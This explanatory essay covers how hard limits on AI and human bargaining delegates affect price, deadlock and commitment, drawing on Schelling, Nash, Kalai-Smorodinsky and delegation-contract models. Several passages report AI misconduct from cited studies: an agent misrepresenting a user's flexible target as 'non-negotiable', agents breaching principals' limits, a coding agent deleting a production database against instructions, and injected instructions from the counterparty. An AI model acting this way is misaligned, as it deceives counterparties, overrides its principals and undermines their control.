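# How hard limits on AI delegates change bargaining between agents

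## What a hard limit on a delegate is, and three things it might do

A person or firm that bargains through an AI agent can set a limit the agent may not cross, such as a lowest selling price. Suppose a seller values her camera at 40 and a buyer values it at 100. Each has told an AI agent to settle the price with the other's agent.

Any price between 40 and 100 leaves both people better off than no sale. At a price p, the seller gains p − 40 and the buyer gains 100 − p, so their gains always add up to 60. This total gain over no deal is called the surplus, and the price affects only how they divide it.

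If the talks fail, the seller still has a camera worth 40 to her and the buyer still has his money. A side's disagreement payoff is what it gets without a deal. Measured as a gain, it is zero for both sides here, but it can be higher. In an example from Muthoo's *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000), a seller values a house at £50,000 and a buyer values it at £70,000. If they fail to agree, the seller would make a profit of £3,000 from another buyer, and the buyer would make a profit of £7,000 on another house. The seller would then do better to walk away from any price below £53,000, and the buyer from any price above £63,000, so the surplus left to divide falls from £20,000 to £10,000.

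The usual baseline for the price is the midpoint of the range, which for the camera is 70 and gives each side 30. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, points to two separate justifications for an even split, one from John Nash in 1950 and one from Ariel Rubinstein in 1982. Nash set conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet and showed that only the price that maximizes the product of the two gains meets them. For the camera that product is (p − 40)(100 − p), which is 900 at a price of 70 and 800 at 60 or 80. Rubinstein had the players take turns making offers, with delay reducing the value of a deal to them, and players who are equally impatient and can reply quickly settle close to the middle. Unequal patience moves the price, so a camera that sells for 85 doesn't prove that anyone set a limit. In Muthoo's example, a very patient seller facing a desperate buyer might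 get £69,000 for the house.

### Limits, instructions, incentives and developers' rules

The seller and the buyer are the principals, the people or firms on whose behalf a delegate, human or AI, bargains. The relationship is an old one in law. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests AI agents that negotiate refunds, bills and private sales. It says the principal hands over authority to bind her, private information and a stake in the outcome.

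A hard limit is a boundary that the principal sets and the delegate cannot cross. Suppose the seller's agent cannot accept less than 80, even though the seller herself would sell at 60. The range of prices the two agents can agree on shrinks from 40–100 to 80–100, which excludes the even split at 70. This limit is binding because it rules out the deal the agents would otherwise have made. A floor of 50 is just as hard, but it does not bind because the agents would have agreed on 70 anyway.

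A soft instruction is a wish, target or style that the delegate may depart from, such as "try for 80" or "don't seem eager". Real mandates often mix soft instructions with hard limits. In Liu's test, the simulated principal sets a hard limit, a value below which the agent must never accept, and a higher value above which it may accept without asking. Between the two values, the agent must first get approval, which the principal can still give during the talks.

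The other side may have trouble telling a target from a limit, because the delegate can present either one as the other. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) call it "preference hardening" when an AI agent presents its user's flexible wish as a fixed constraint. In one of their simulated negotiations, the user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable", even though the agent could still have accepted less.

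An incentive contract changes the delegate's aims without restricting its options. The seller might pay a human broker a commission only on the part of the price above 80. The broker then has a strong reason to hold out for more, but he can still accept 79. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) distinguished between giving a bargaining agent instructions that are difficult or impossible to change and bringing in an agent with incentives of its own. Economists later built a large theory on the incentive version. In *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, Xie (2026) contrasts his model, in which buyer and seller choose machine-enforced mandates before they trade, with work by Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd on owners who publicly distort their managers' pay to change how rival firms react.

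AI agents also have a counterpart to the incentive contract. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), a principal who fears threats gives her agent the extra goal of preventing some action she does not otherwise mind. She has the agent care about this action as much as about the harm she fears, in the hope that anyone who threatens the agent will threaten that action instead. This is a change of goals rather than a limit, because the agent can still give in.

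The company that trains the model adds rules of its own. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its model to be honest and considerate towards the other party when it negotiates for someone, but not to represent that party's interests. Businesses that build on the model can adjust its behaviour within Anthropic's bounds, and users can adjust it further within the bounds the business allows. Anthropic also sets "hard constraints", under which the model should never engage in a few high-stakes behaviours. These are easily confused with a delegate's hard limit, but they apply whoever the model is working for, including both sides if both use the same model, and they do not fix a price for either. Anthropic also counts itself among the model's "principals", but in bargaining theory the word means only the party the delegate bargains for.

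### Enforced by software, or only written in the prompt

A principal can write a limit into the prompt, the text that instructs the model, or build it into software that stands between the model and the other side. A limit in the prompt, however firmly worded, works only if the model follows it. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, has a prompt with a section headed "Hard Rules", which includes the rule "Never ACCEPT a price strictly above reservation_price". The reason given in the prompt is that such a purchase is worth less than making no deal, which is worth zero.

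*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. The model may well comply, but nothing guarantees it. Baracaldo cites a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. She also lists attacks in which an outsider plants instructions in text that the model reads. Such attacks matter more in a negotiation than in most tasks, because the other side writes half of the conversation and profits if the limit fails. A leaky limit is one that the principal means to be hard but that sometimes fails.

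To enforce a limit in software, Baracaldo recommends the design that security engineers have long used for access control. Suppose the seller's agent tries to accept 76 when the seller's floor is 80. A checkpoint outside the model intercepts the message before it leaves and passes it to a separate component, which looks up the floor and returns a refusal. The acceptance never reaches the buyer, even if the buyer's agent has persuaded the model to agree. This only works for rules precise enough for a program to check, such as a price floor. A vaguer instruction, such as "Don't let them push you around", has to stay in the prompt.

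Enforcing a limit is also separate from telling anyone about it. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), an experiment on coding agents, notes that systems that enforce a spending cap may also disclose it to the agent, which makes the effects of enforcement and disclosure hard to distinguish. In bargaining, the other side's knowledge matters too. A limit is observable if the other side can see and verify it before bargaining. A message saying "I can't go below 80" does not make a limit observable, because an agent with no limit can send the same message.

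### Reasons that have nothing to do with strategy

Most reasons a principal might give for setting a limit do not involve the other side. One is distrust of the delegate. Liu ran 17 open-weight models through his scenarios and found that 48% of the agreements they reached breached at least one duty to the principal, for instance by accepting terms below her limit or by disclosing it. The rate ranged from 18% to 96% across models. Liu ran them with step-by-step reasoning switched off or turned low, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest systems now on sale, but they are still reason enough for a principal to set a floor.

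A limit may also reflect what the principal can afford. Firms cap their coding agents' spending to control costs, and a buyer who values a camera at 100 may have only 65 in the bank. Or the limit may reflect the agent's legal authority. The American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, which Liu uses as his standard, requires an agent to act only within the authority the principal has actually given it. A purchasing officer with a signing limit cannot sign above it, and presumably neither can the software acting for her.

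Limits like these might change a negotiation even when nobody meant them to. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, offers this as a conjecture to test. Firms' routine engineering choices, such as a check that blocks unprofitable deals or a cap on the number of rounds, might work as credible commitments towards the other side. The logic is sound as far as it goes, since a buyer's agent facing a floor of 80 has the same choice whatever the seller's motive was.

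The motive affects where the limit sits. A seller who only wants protection from a careless agent will put the floor near 40, her own value for the camera, where it rarely constrains the agent. A seller who wants a better price has to put it above 70. Affordability is an intermediate case, because the buyer with 65 in the bank has a limit that excludes the even split but would have preferred not to have it.

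### Schelling's idea

Two bargainers who both know the range of prices they would both accept have no obvious place to stop. Whatever price one of them insists on, both know that he would give way rather than lose the deal. Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to concede, so that in bargaining "weakness is often strength". He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party: if he pays more than $16,000 for the house, he forfeits $5,000. Paying $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than not buying, so a seller who knows about the bet must take $16,000 or lose the sale. A delegate can serve the same purpose. If a board authorises its agent to pay $16,000 "but not a cent more" and cannot meet again for months, the agent cannot offer more. The bet and the board's instruction are both commitment devices, meaning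 anything that removes or penalises one's own later options so that others adjust to it. Schelling's conditions were that the seller must be able to see the device and must not have already committed herself to $19,000.

Software agents look well suited to the role. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can step in, which gives people a reason to hand them to AI agents. But if no human can step in, a mistaken commitment is also hard to undo.

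### Three candidate effects

The limit may move the price in its owner's favour. The seller sets a floor of 80, the buyer's agent finds that it can have the camera for 80 or not at all, and it pays. The seller's gain rises from 30 to 40 and the buyer's falls from 30 to 20. The formal argument for such a gain needs conditions on what the buyer knows and when. To test the claim, a researcher would compare bargains under a limit with otherwise identical bargains without one, including those that fail. Suppose that without limits half of all sales close at 60 and half at 80. If a floor of 80 changes nobody's behaviour, the sales at 60 are lost and the average price of completed sales rises from 70 to 80. But the sellers' average gain over all bargains, counting a failed one as zero, falls from 30 to 20. The test therefore has to use the average over all bargains. A seller who could have had 70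 for certain does better on average with a floor of 80 only if the sale at 80 goes through more than three times in four.

If a seller can gain from a floor of 80, a buyer can gain from a ceiling of 60, so each has reason to set the tougher limit. A delegation race is a situation in which each side gains by giving its delegate a harder limit than the other's, but both end up worse off. Hammond and colleagues use the broader term "commitment race" for such a contest between any actors who can bind themselves. Two tough limits in the same negotiation are weak evidence for a race, because both principals may just distrust their software. An experimenter could test for a race by letting principals choose their limits and randomly varying whether the other side can set one too. In a race, limits should get harder when the opponent can also set them, and both sides should end up with less than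 if neither could set one. Limits that come from distrust should stay about the same whether or not the opponent can set one.

A hard limit may also prevent a deal. If one side has a floor of 80 and the other a ceiling of 60, no price satisfies both agents, and the principals lose the whole surplus of 60. This is deadlock, in which the agents make no deal although some deal would have left both principals better off. Deadlock can happen without a race. Schelling describes two bargainers who commit themselves by letter, each signing before the other's letter arrives. One side can also cause deadlock alone, for instance if the seller overestimates how much the buyer will pay and sets her floor at 105.

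Evidence that limits prevent deals would be a higher failure rate with limits than without them, among pairs who could both have gained from a deal. The comparison matters because negotiations also fail when nobody has set a limit. For example, Muthoo's house seller may know that her house is sound while the buyer fears that it is not. He then offers less than a sound house is worth to her, and they miss a sale that would have suited both.

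Experimenters can avoid much of this difficulty by fixing the stakes themselves. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a known sum, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, both players get nothing or fixed fallback payments. The responder may state her minimum acceptable offer in advance. That figure is a hard limit if the experimenter applies it automatically, but only a statement of intent if the responder can still change her mind when the offer arrives.

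## Theory: when one side's limit wins a better price

### Schelling's argument

Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by limiting his own options. He recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, when he was reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding work of game theory, but not the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing examples.

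Schelling's 1956 essay is about the part of bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The buyer can say he won't pay more than $16,000, but a seller who knows what the house is worth to him has no reason to believe him. Schelling advises the buyer to "make it true". If the buyer wants the house because it is near his business, he could move the business so that the house really is worth only $16,000 to him. But then he would be no better off than if he had paid the higher price. The $5,000 bet is better because it lowers the most he will pay without lowering what the house is worth to him.

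The forfeit must be at least $4,000 to keep the buyer from going above $16,000. With only $1,000 at stake, he would still go up to $19,000. A hard limit on a delegate doesn't depend on the size of a forfeit, because it rules out higher prices instead of making them more expensive.

Schelling found limits on delegates throughout public life. If the American executive is free to negotiate tariffs, its partners may believe that it would rather concede than break off the talks. If a statute constrains it and Congress will not meet in time to change the law, its position is firm. Union leaders who expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that $2 is within reach and that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less. This reduces the leaders' own authority, so management faces a strike that they could not call off. A principal can get the same effect by sending a messenger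 with an offer and staying too far away to be reached before time runs out.

A principal can also choose a delegate who wants something different from what she wants. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book first published in 1960, gives a small game as an illustration. A man chooses left or right, and a woman who has seen his choice answers with top or bottom. These are the payoffs, with his first:

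| | He chooses left | He chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| She answers top | 3, 5 | 2, 0 |
| She answers bottom | 4, 0 | 5, 1 |

If the woman plays for herself, she answers left with top and right with bottom, so the man chooses right and she gets 1. Suppose instead that she irrevocably hands her move to an agent who does better from top whatever the man chooses. The agent will always play top, so going right would give the man only 2. He therefore goes left, and she gets 5. She keeps 3 even if she has to pay the agent 2 out of that.

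### The conditions

In all these cases the other side must know about the limit before it settles its own position. Otherwise, as Schelling puts it, the limit is "a needless surrender of flexibility".

The owner must also be unable to withdraw the limit. Even the bet on the house might not hold, because the seller could find the third party and offer him a modest sum to release the buyer. The seller could threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party would collect nothing. A limit may therefore be worth much less if it is secret or open to renegotiation.

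The deal must still leave the other side better off than no deal. If the seller would rather keep the house than take $16,000, the bet prevents the sale. Schelling noted that all his examples shared this danger of an immovable position. He also acknowledged that a seller who would gain from the sale might be angry enough to refuse it out of spite.

Finally, the other side must not have set an incompatible limit. *Have your lawyer call my lawyer* (Jones, 1989) models two parties who each choose a negotiator at the same time. One party may gain at the other's expense, but often both do worse than if they had represented themselves.

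### An ultimatum game in reverse

Schelling compared commitment to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which asks who could still have prevented an accident. A bargainer who binds himself leaves the other side with the last chance to prevent a breakdown, so it must choose between a poor deal and no deal.

An ultimatum game shows how much this can be worth. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) analyses a version in which two players divide 12 euros. If they fail to agree, the proposer gets 2 euros and the responder gets nothing, so a deal adds 10 euros to their joint payoff. If both players care only about their own money and choose a deal when indifferent, the responder accepts any offer, even zero, and the proposer takes all 12 euros.

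Now suppose the responder first announces a minimum that she cannot go back on. If she demands 6, the proposer meets the demand, because he keeps 6 by agreeing and gets only 2 by refusing. He meets any demand up to 10 for the same reason, though at 10 he gets 2 either way. If she demands 11, he prefers no deal and she gets nothing. Her best demand is therefore 10. This gives her the whole surplus, which went to the proposer before because he made the offer.

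The gain depends on the proposer seeing the demand. In Chlaß and Miettinen's ordinary ultimatum game, the responder also fixes a minimum before she learns the offer, but the proposer doesn't see it, and in theory he still keeps everything. The predicted demand in the reversed game leaves no margin for error, because a responder who demanded one euro more would lose all 10. In Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, responders demanded much less than predicted.

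### Two predictions for a moderate floor

By the same reasoning, the seller of the camera, who values it at 40, should set her floor just under the buyer's value of 100. Most principals would probably choose a more moderate limit. Predicting the price in that case requires a theory of how two agents settle within the range the limit leaves open.

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumed two rational bargainers with equal skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out the four conditions that only Nash's solution, the deal with the largest product of gains, can meet:

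- No other deal would make one side better off without hurting the other.
- Two sides in identical positions get identical gains.
- The units in which anyone measures a side's gains make no difference.
- If some possible deals disappear but the original settlement is still available, the settlement stays the same.

The last condition determines how a floor affects the price. Without a limit, the agents settle at 70. A floor of 60 rules out prices from 40 to 60, but 70 is still available, so the price stays at 70. A floor of 85 rules out 70. Among the remaining prices, 85 gives the largest product of the gains, 45 × 15 = 675, compared with 500 at a price of 90, so the camera sells for 85. The seller's gain rises from 30 to 45, and the buyer's falls from 30 to 15. In general, the price is 70 or the floor, whichever is higher, as long as the floor is at most 100.

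Nash defended this condition by arguing that if two people would settle on a certain deal when every deal was possible, they should be willing to agree in advance not to consider some of the others. This argument is persuasive when both people accept the restriction, but less so when the seller imposes it alone and removes only prices the buyer would have liked.

The condition is controversial, and according to Kıbrıs, the dispute led to a rival solution. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that keeping the first three conditions but replacing the last with one called monotonicity also leads to a single solution. Monotonicity requires that if the most one player could get goes up for every gain the other player might demand, the first player must not end up with less. Under the resulting rule, each side gets the same fraction of the most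 it could gain from any deal that both would accept.

Without a floor, the most either side could gain from the camera is 60, so each gets half of that and the price is again 70. With a floor of 60, the seller could still gain as much as 60, but the buyer could gain at most 40. Their gains must still add up to 60, so each gets 60% of its maximum. That is 36 for the seller and 24 for the buyer, and the price is 76. For any floor *f* between 40 and 100, the formula is

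price = 40 + 3600 / (160 − *f*).

A floor of 85 gives a price of 88, slightly higher than Nash's solution does.

The two solutions therefore give different predictions for limits that are not binding. A floor below the expected price has no effect under Nash's solution, but under Kalai and Smorodinsky's it raises the price by reducing the best outcome the buyer could hope for. An experimenter could test this difference by imposing floors that rule out only deals nobody expected to make. Under both solutions, a higher floor never hurts the seller until it passes 100, but this result depends on the assumption that she knows where that threshold is.

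### When the seller does not know what the buyer would pay

Suppose instead that the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 40 to 100, and the seller has to set her floor before she knows that value. Her agent then learns the value and splits the surplus evenly with the buyer's agent, unless an even split would put the price below the floor. In that case the camera sells at the floor if the buyer values it at least that highly, and otherwise it doesn't sell.

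The buyer values the camera at 70 on average, so with no floor the average surplus is 30 and each side expects to gain 15. A floor of 60 divides the possible buyers into three equal groups. Those with values below 60 buy nothing. Those with values from 60 to 80 would have paid between 50 and 60 but now pay 60, so the seller gains 20. Those with values above 80 still pay between 60 and 70, and the seller gains 25 on average. Her expected gain is therefore (0 + 20 + 25) / 3 = 15, the same as with no floor.

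The same thing happens with every floor up to 70, because the seller's gain from a slightly higher floor exactly cancels the loss. Raising the floor from 60 to 61 loses the buyers with values between 60 and 61. They are about one in 60 of all buyers, and the seller would have gained 20 from each, so the average loss per buyer is 20/60. Buyers with values from about 60 to 80, who are 20 in 60, each pay 1 more, so the average gain is also 20/60.

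With a floor of 70, half of the bargains fail. The rest settle at 70, because an even split would never give a higher price, so the floor works like a fixed price in a shop. The seller gains 30 half the time, or 15 on average. The average surplus over all bargains falls from 30 to 22.5, and the buyer bears the whole loss, with an expected gain that drops from 15 to 7.5. A floor above 70 hurts the seller too. At 80, for example, she gains 40 a third of the time, or 13.3 on average.

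A seller who dislikes risk would do better without a floor, because a floor of 70 makes her gain either 0 or 30, when it could otherwise be anything between 0 and 30.

The exact tie depends on the even split. A floor is most useful to a seller who would otherwise get a small share of the surplus. If she is a weak bargainer who would get only a third without a floor, a floor of 70 raises her expected gain from 10 to 15. If she is a strong bargainer who would get two thirds, the same floor lowers it from 20 to 16.25.

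The result also depends on how widely buyers' values vary. If the seller knows that every buyer values the camera at between 70 and 100, she can set a floor of 70 without losing any sales. The even split would have given prices from 55 to 70, so every buyer now pays at least as much as before. Her expected gain rises from 22.5 to 30, and the total gain does not change. Schelling's example is the extreme case, in which the seller and the buyer know each other's values exactly.

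### A minimum price with commission above it

In these calculations the floor only removes prices, and the agents bargain over the rest as before. The floor has a stronger effect if it also changes what the delegate is bargaining for. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* (Cai and Cont, 2001) models a seller who hires a delegate and pays him a fixed sum in advance, plus a commission on whatever he gets above a minimum price. If he sells for less than the minimum, he owes her money. The buyer can see the contract, and nobody can renegotiate it. After signing it, the delegate meets the buyer, learns how much the buyer values the good, and bargains over the price.

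The delegate earns no commission on a sale at the minimum price, so he bargains as though that price were his own break-even point. If the minimum is *z*, the buyer's value is *v* and the delegate's bargaining power gets him a share *r* of whatever there is to divide, the price is

*p* = *z* + *r*(*v* − *z*).

If the minimum is 60, the buyer values the camera at 100, and the two sides evenly split the 40 between those figures, the price is 80. The price is the same whether the delegate's commission is 5% or 30%, because changing the rate only rescales his reward.

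In this model, a higher minimum raises the price for every buyer who still buys, including those who would have paid more than the minimum anyway, so the seller gains even when she does not know the buyer's value. If she raises the minimum by 1, she gets 1 − *r* more from every completed sale but loses the buyers who were just willing to pay the old minimum. At the best minimum, this gain and loss are equal. For the uncertain buyer of the camera and an even split, the best minimum is 60. It raises the seller's expected gain from 15 to 20, before she pays the delegate, and a third of sales fail.

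The table compares the three ways of settling a price. Without a floor, all three give a price of 70 when the buyer is known to value the camera at 100, and an expected gain of 15 when his value is uncertain.

| How the agents settle | Price with a floor of 60, buyer's value 100 | Price with a floor of 85, buyer's value 100 | Seller's expected gain with a floor of 60, buyer's value uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
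| Nash's solution | 70 | 85 | 15 |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution | 76 | 88 | 18 |
| Even split of what lies above the floor | 80 | 92.5 | 20 |

In the last column, the same third of sales fails under every rule, and the average surplus falls from 30 to 26.7. With the same sales lost, the seller earns more when the floor also affects the prices above it. For a software agent, the corresponding choice may be between the instructions "never accept less than 60" and "treat 60 as your break-even price".

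Cai and Cont also give a numerical example in which buyers' values range evenly from 10 to 950 and the good costs the seller nothing. The delegate can put in effort to bargain better, but the seller cannot observe this effort or how much he dislikes making it. Her best minimum price is about 378, depending slightly on the delegate. These are the average results:

| | Contract has no effect on bargaining | With the best minimum price |
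|---|---|---|
| Seller's expected gain | 170 | 281 |
| Buyer's expected gain | 256 | 115 |
| Bargains that fail | 0% | 39% |
| Share of total surplus lost to failed bargains | 0% | 16% |

The seller's gain rises by 66%. The failed bargains account for only 16% of the surplus because they all involve buyers who didn't value the good very highly.

These sales fail even though the delegate and the buyer both know they would be worthwhile, because the delegate would have to pay for making them. The seller signed one contract to cover every possible buyer, and the terms that get more from keen buyers exclude the rest. If she knew each buyer's value in advance, she could set the minimum at that value, and no sale would fail.

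In Cai and Cont's model, a minimum price up to the lowest value a buyer might have loses the seller no sales, so she should set it at least that high. Whether she goes higher and gives up some sales depends on how widely buyers' values vary. If the values are spread evenly and the highest possible gain from a sale is at most twice the lowest, she goes no higher. The best minimum falls as her delegate's bargaining power rises, because a delegate who already gets most of the surplus has little to gain from a minimum. If the delegate has no bargaining power, the best minimum is the price a shop would set if it never haggled.

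A requirement that others approve the deal can work similarly. Haller and Holden (1997), in *Ratification Requirement and Bargaining Power*, study a group that sends an agent to negotiate but must ratify the result by more than a simple majority. The rule can get the group a larger share of the surplus, because the agent has to bring back a deal that satisfies the group's more demanding members. It also lets a minority reject a deal that would have been good for the group.

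Cai and Cont think American car dealers may use minimum prices in the same way. Salespeople typically earn 25–30% of the profit on each car, but the dealer calculates that profit from the manufacturer's invoice price. The dealer's real cost is lower, because the manufacturer later pays back part of the invoice and offers other rebates. A salesperson therefore has no reason to sell below the invoice price, even when the dealer would still make money. The practice fits the theory, but it doesn't show that dealers adopted it to bargain harder. Cai and Cont knew of no empirical study that had found principals using delegates strategically.

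## Theory: what happens if the limit is secret or can be changed

In Cai and Cont's model, the seller gained from her minimum price because the buyer could read the contract and nobody could change it. Many limits meet neither condition. Someone who types a minimum price into an app usually keeps it secret and can usually edit it later.

Both conditions are easiest to study when the buyer makes one final offer in whole numbers. The seller values the camera at 40, and the buyer values it at 100. Without a floor, the seller would accept 41, so the buyer has no reason to offer more. If he can see that her agent has a floor of 85, he offers 85, and her gain rises from 1 to 45.

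Suppose the buyer can't see the floor. His offer then depends only on what he expects, so it is the same whether or not the floor exists. If he expects no floor, he offers 41. An agent with a floor of 85 turns this down, and the seller loses the 1 she would have gained. If he expects a floor of 85, he offers 85, and the seller would get that price even if she had never set a floor.

### Contracts everyone can see, and contracts nobody else can see

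Economists first developed the general theory of delegates' contracts for public contracts. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, studied games in which players hire agents to play for them and everyone knows the agents' contracts. They showed that every Pareto optimal outcome, meaning one where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, can become the only equilibrium of the game with delegates. In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. The paper's version also excludes threats that a player would not carry out.

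Every sale of the camera at a price from 40 to 100 is Pareto optimal. Delegates could settle on 75 if the seller pays her agent a fee only for a price of at least 75, and the buyer pays his only for a price of at most 75. Both agents then earn a fee only at exactly 75. If the seller raised her target to 80, no price would earn both agents a fee and she would lose the sale. If she lowered it, she still couldn't get more than 75. Similar contracts would support a price of 50 or 95, so making contracts public lets them affect the price but does not determine whom they favour. Fershtman and colleagues prove a stronger result than this example, in which the chosen outcome is the only equilibrium.

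Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that contracts cannot commit a player when outsiders cannot see them, in the sense that the game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with delegates as without. (In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. This is a different idea from Nash's bargaining solution.) A hidden contract can't influence the other side, so the principal must take the other side's behaviour as given. Her best response is whatever she would have done in person, so she writes a contract that makes her agent do that.

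For this argument, Katz assumed that everyone knows some contract solves the usual problems between a principal and an agent, such as getting the agent to work hard, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. He thought that these conditions typically fail. When they do, he argued, terms that the principal includes only to motivate the agent or share risk with him may also serve as a commitment towards outsiders.

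A floor that a seller sets because she distrusts her software could have the same side effect. She wants the floor whether or not buyers know about it, so a buyer who knows that most sellers set one can expect it without seeing it. But a purely protective floor will be near 40, and expecting it would hardly change his offer.

### When a hidden limit can still matter

Katz's result allows hidden contracts to matter in games with more than one Nash equilibrium, such as the ultimatum game. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) uses a small version in which the proposer can make a low offer, which gives him $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which gives him $1 and her $5. If she refuses, both get nothing. A responder who plays for herself accepts the low offer, so the proposer makes it. In another Nash equilibrium, he makes the high offer because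 he expects her to refuse the low one, but this depends on a threat she would not carry out.

Suppose she can hire a delegate under one of two contracts. The tough contract pays the delegate for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one, and the weak contract pays the delegate for accepting either. The proposer knows he is facing a delegate but can't see the contract. A high offer earns the proposer $1 under either contract. A low offer earns him $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough. He should therefore make the high offer only if he thinks the chance of a tough contract is at least four in five.

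Either expectation can sustain itself. If the proposer expects any delegate to have a weak contract, he will make the low offer, so the responder will not pay for a delegate. If he expects a tough contract, he will make the high offer, and the responder will gain from hiring a delegate as long as it costs her less than $4 in total.

Koçkesen and Ok find the second case more plausible. A delegate with a weak contract would accept the same low offer the responder would have accepted herself, so she would gain nothing by paying him. A proposer who meets a delegate should therefore conclude that the contract is tough. The proposer might instead think that the responder hired the delegate by mistake, but Koçkesen and Ok consider this unlikely because hiring someone takes time and effort.

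This inference is much weaker for AI agents. People may let software bargain for them just to save time, and it may cost them almost nothing. A buyer who meets an AI agent therefore has little reason to conclude that it has a high floor.

Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, also found situations where a player gains from using a delegate with a hidden mandate, even though she could have played the game herself. The potential gain depends on whether the principal gives the delegate incentives or instructions, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely the other side is to observe the delegation. Repetition could help because a buyer can see refusals even when the seller's floor is hidden. After several offers of 60 have been refused, the buyer may infer that there is a floor.

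In the camera example, even a small chance that the buyer will see the seller's floor can make it worth setting. Suppose he may or may not learn, before his final offer, whether she has one. If he doesn't, he assumes there is none and offers 41. With a floor of 85, the seller gains 45 if he sees it and nothing if he doesn't. Without a floor, she always gains 1. So the floor is worth setting if the chance that he sees it is more than one in 45. A buyer who knows the chance is higher than this can work out that she will set the floor, so he should offer 85 even when he can't see it.

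This assumes that what the buyer sees is accurate. *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2000) cites a 1995 result by Bagwell that any noise in observing the first mover's choice removes the advantage of moving first. Suppose the buyer is certain that the seller has set a floor of 85, and checks with a scan that is wrong one time in a hundred. If the scan finds no floor, he concludes that the scan is wrong and still offers 85. But then the seller could drop the floor without losing anything, so the buyer had no good reason to be certain.

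A buyer might also know how the seller chose her floor without knowing what it is. *Equilibrium opacity in ultimatum‐offer bargaining* (Konrad and Thum, 2020) models a seller and a buyer who know each other's values but can choose delegates with random reservation prices. Suppose the lowest price the seller's agent will accept is equally likely to be 25 or 55, with an average equal to her own value of 40. If the buyer offers 25, he gets the camera half the time, for an expected gain of 37.5. If he offers 55, he gains 45 for certain. He therefore offers 55, which is 14 more than he would offer the seller herself. For this to work, he must be sure that the seller really left the price to chance.

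### Changing the floor after an offer arrives

Even a visible floor doesn't help the seller if she can change it at no cost. Suppose the buyer can see the floor of 85 but makes a final offer of 80. The agent can't accept, so it asks the seller what to do. She gains nothing if she keeps the floor and 40 if she lowers it to 80, so she lowers it, even though she set it to avoid selling this cheaply. A buyer who foresees this can offer just 41, and she will lower the floor to that.

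*Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) explains why this holds more generally. A contract changes the outcome only if it would make someone act against its signers' joint interest, for example by turning down 80. If that situation arises, both signers can gain by rewriting the contract. If nothing prevents this, the game ends as it would have without a contract.

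In their version of the ultimatum game, the responder plays for herself but first signs a contract that requires her to make payments to a third party. Accepting a low offer is worth 1 to her and accepting a generous one is worth 3. What the proposer offers in equilibrium depends on the type of contract:

| Can the proposer see the contract? | Can the responder and the third party change it after the offer? | Offer in equilibrium |
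|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Generous |
| No | No | Low or generous |
| Yes or no | Yes, and the third party can see the offer | Low |
| No | Yes, but the third party cannot see the offer | Can be generous |

In the last case, the responder owes the third party a fee if she accepts an offer, and 1 less if she refuses. With a low offer, she does equally well either way, so she is willing to refuse. She would gain from accepting only if she could persuade the third party to lower the fee. But he can't see the offer, and she would like a lower fee after a generous offer too, so he won't lower it. The proposer expects this and makes the generous offer. But in another of Gerratana and Koçkesen's examples, the only outcome that survives renegotiation is the one the players would reach without a contract, even though the third party can't see what the other player did.

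If the camera seller's agent told her that the buyer's final offer was 80 and she couldn't check, she would be in a similar position to the third party. She might suspect the buyer had offered more and refuse to lower the floor. If the agent shows her the whole conversation, she can read the offer herself and has less reason to hold firm.

A floor can also survive because changing it is costly. Suppose the seller's floor is 85 and any change costs her 10. She would not pay 10 to accept an offer of 50, which gains her only 10, but she would pay it to accept 51. The buyer therefore offers 51, and after paying for the change the seller is only 1 better off than with no sale. She would gain 11 if she set the floor at 51 from the start, because the buyer would have to meet it, knowing she would not pay to accept less. A floor of 85 holds only if changing it would cost her at least 44.

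Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, bases a model of bargaining on this idea, which goes back to Schelling. In the model, how far the players can commit themselves depends on how costly it is for them to concede, which in turn depends on what they demand.

The only obstacle to changing a limit may be the time it takes. In *Delegated bargaining and renegotiation*, Bester and Sákovics (2001) consider a seller who can bargain with a buyer in person or send an intermediary. The intermediary can interrupt the talks to renegotiate his contract with the seller. They show that because this takes time, some of the commitment effect survives, and that delegation always brings gains if the players are patient enough. These gains need not be large. If the seller can edit her agent's floor in seconds, there is almost no delay, and the camera example suggests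 that the floor will win her very little.

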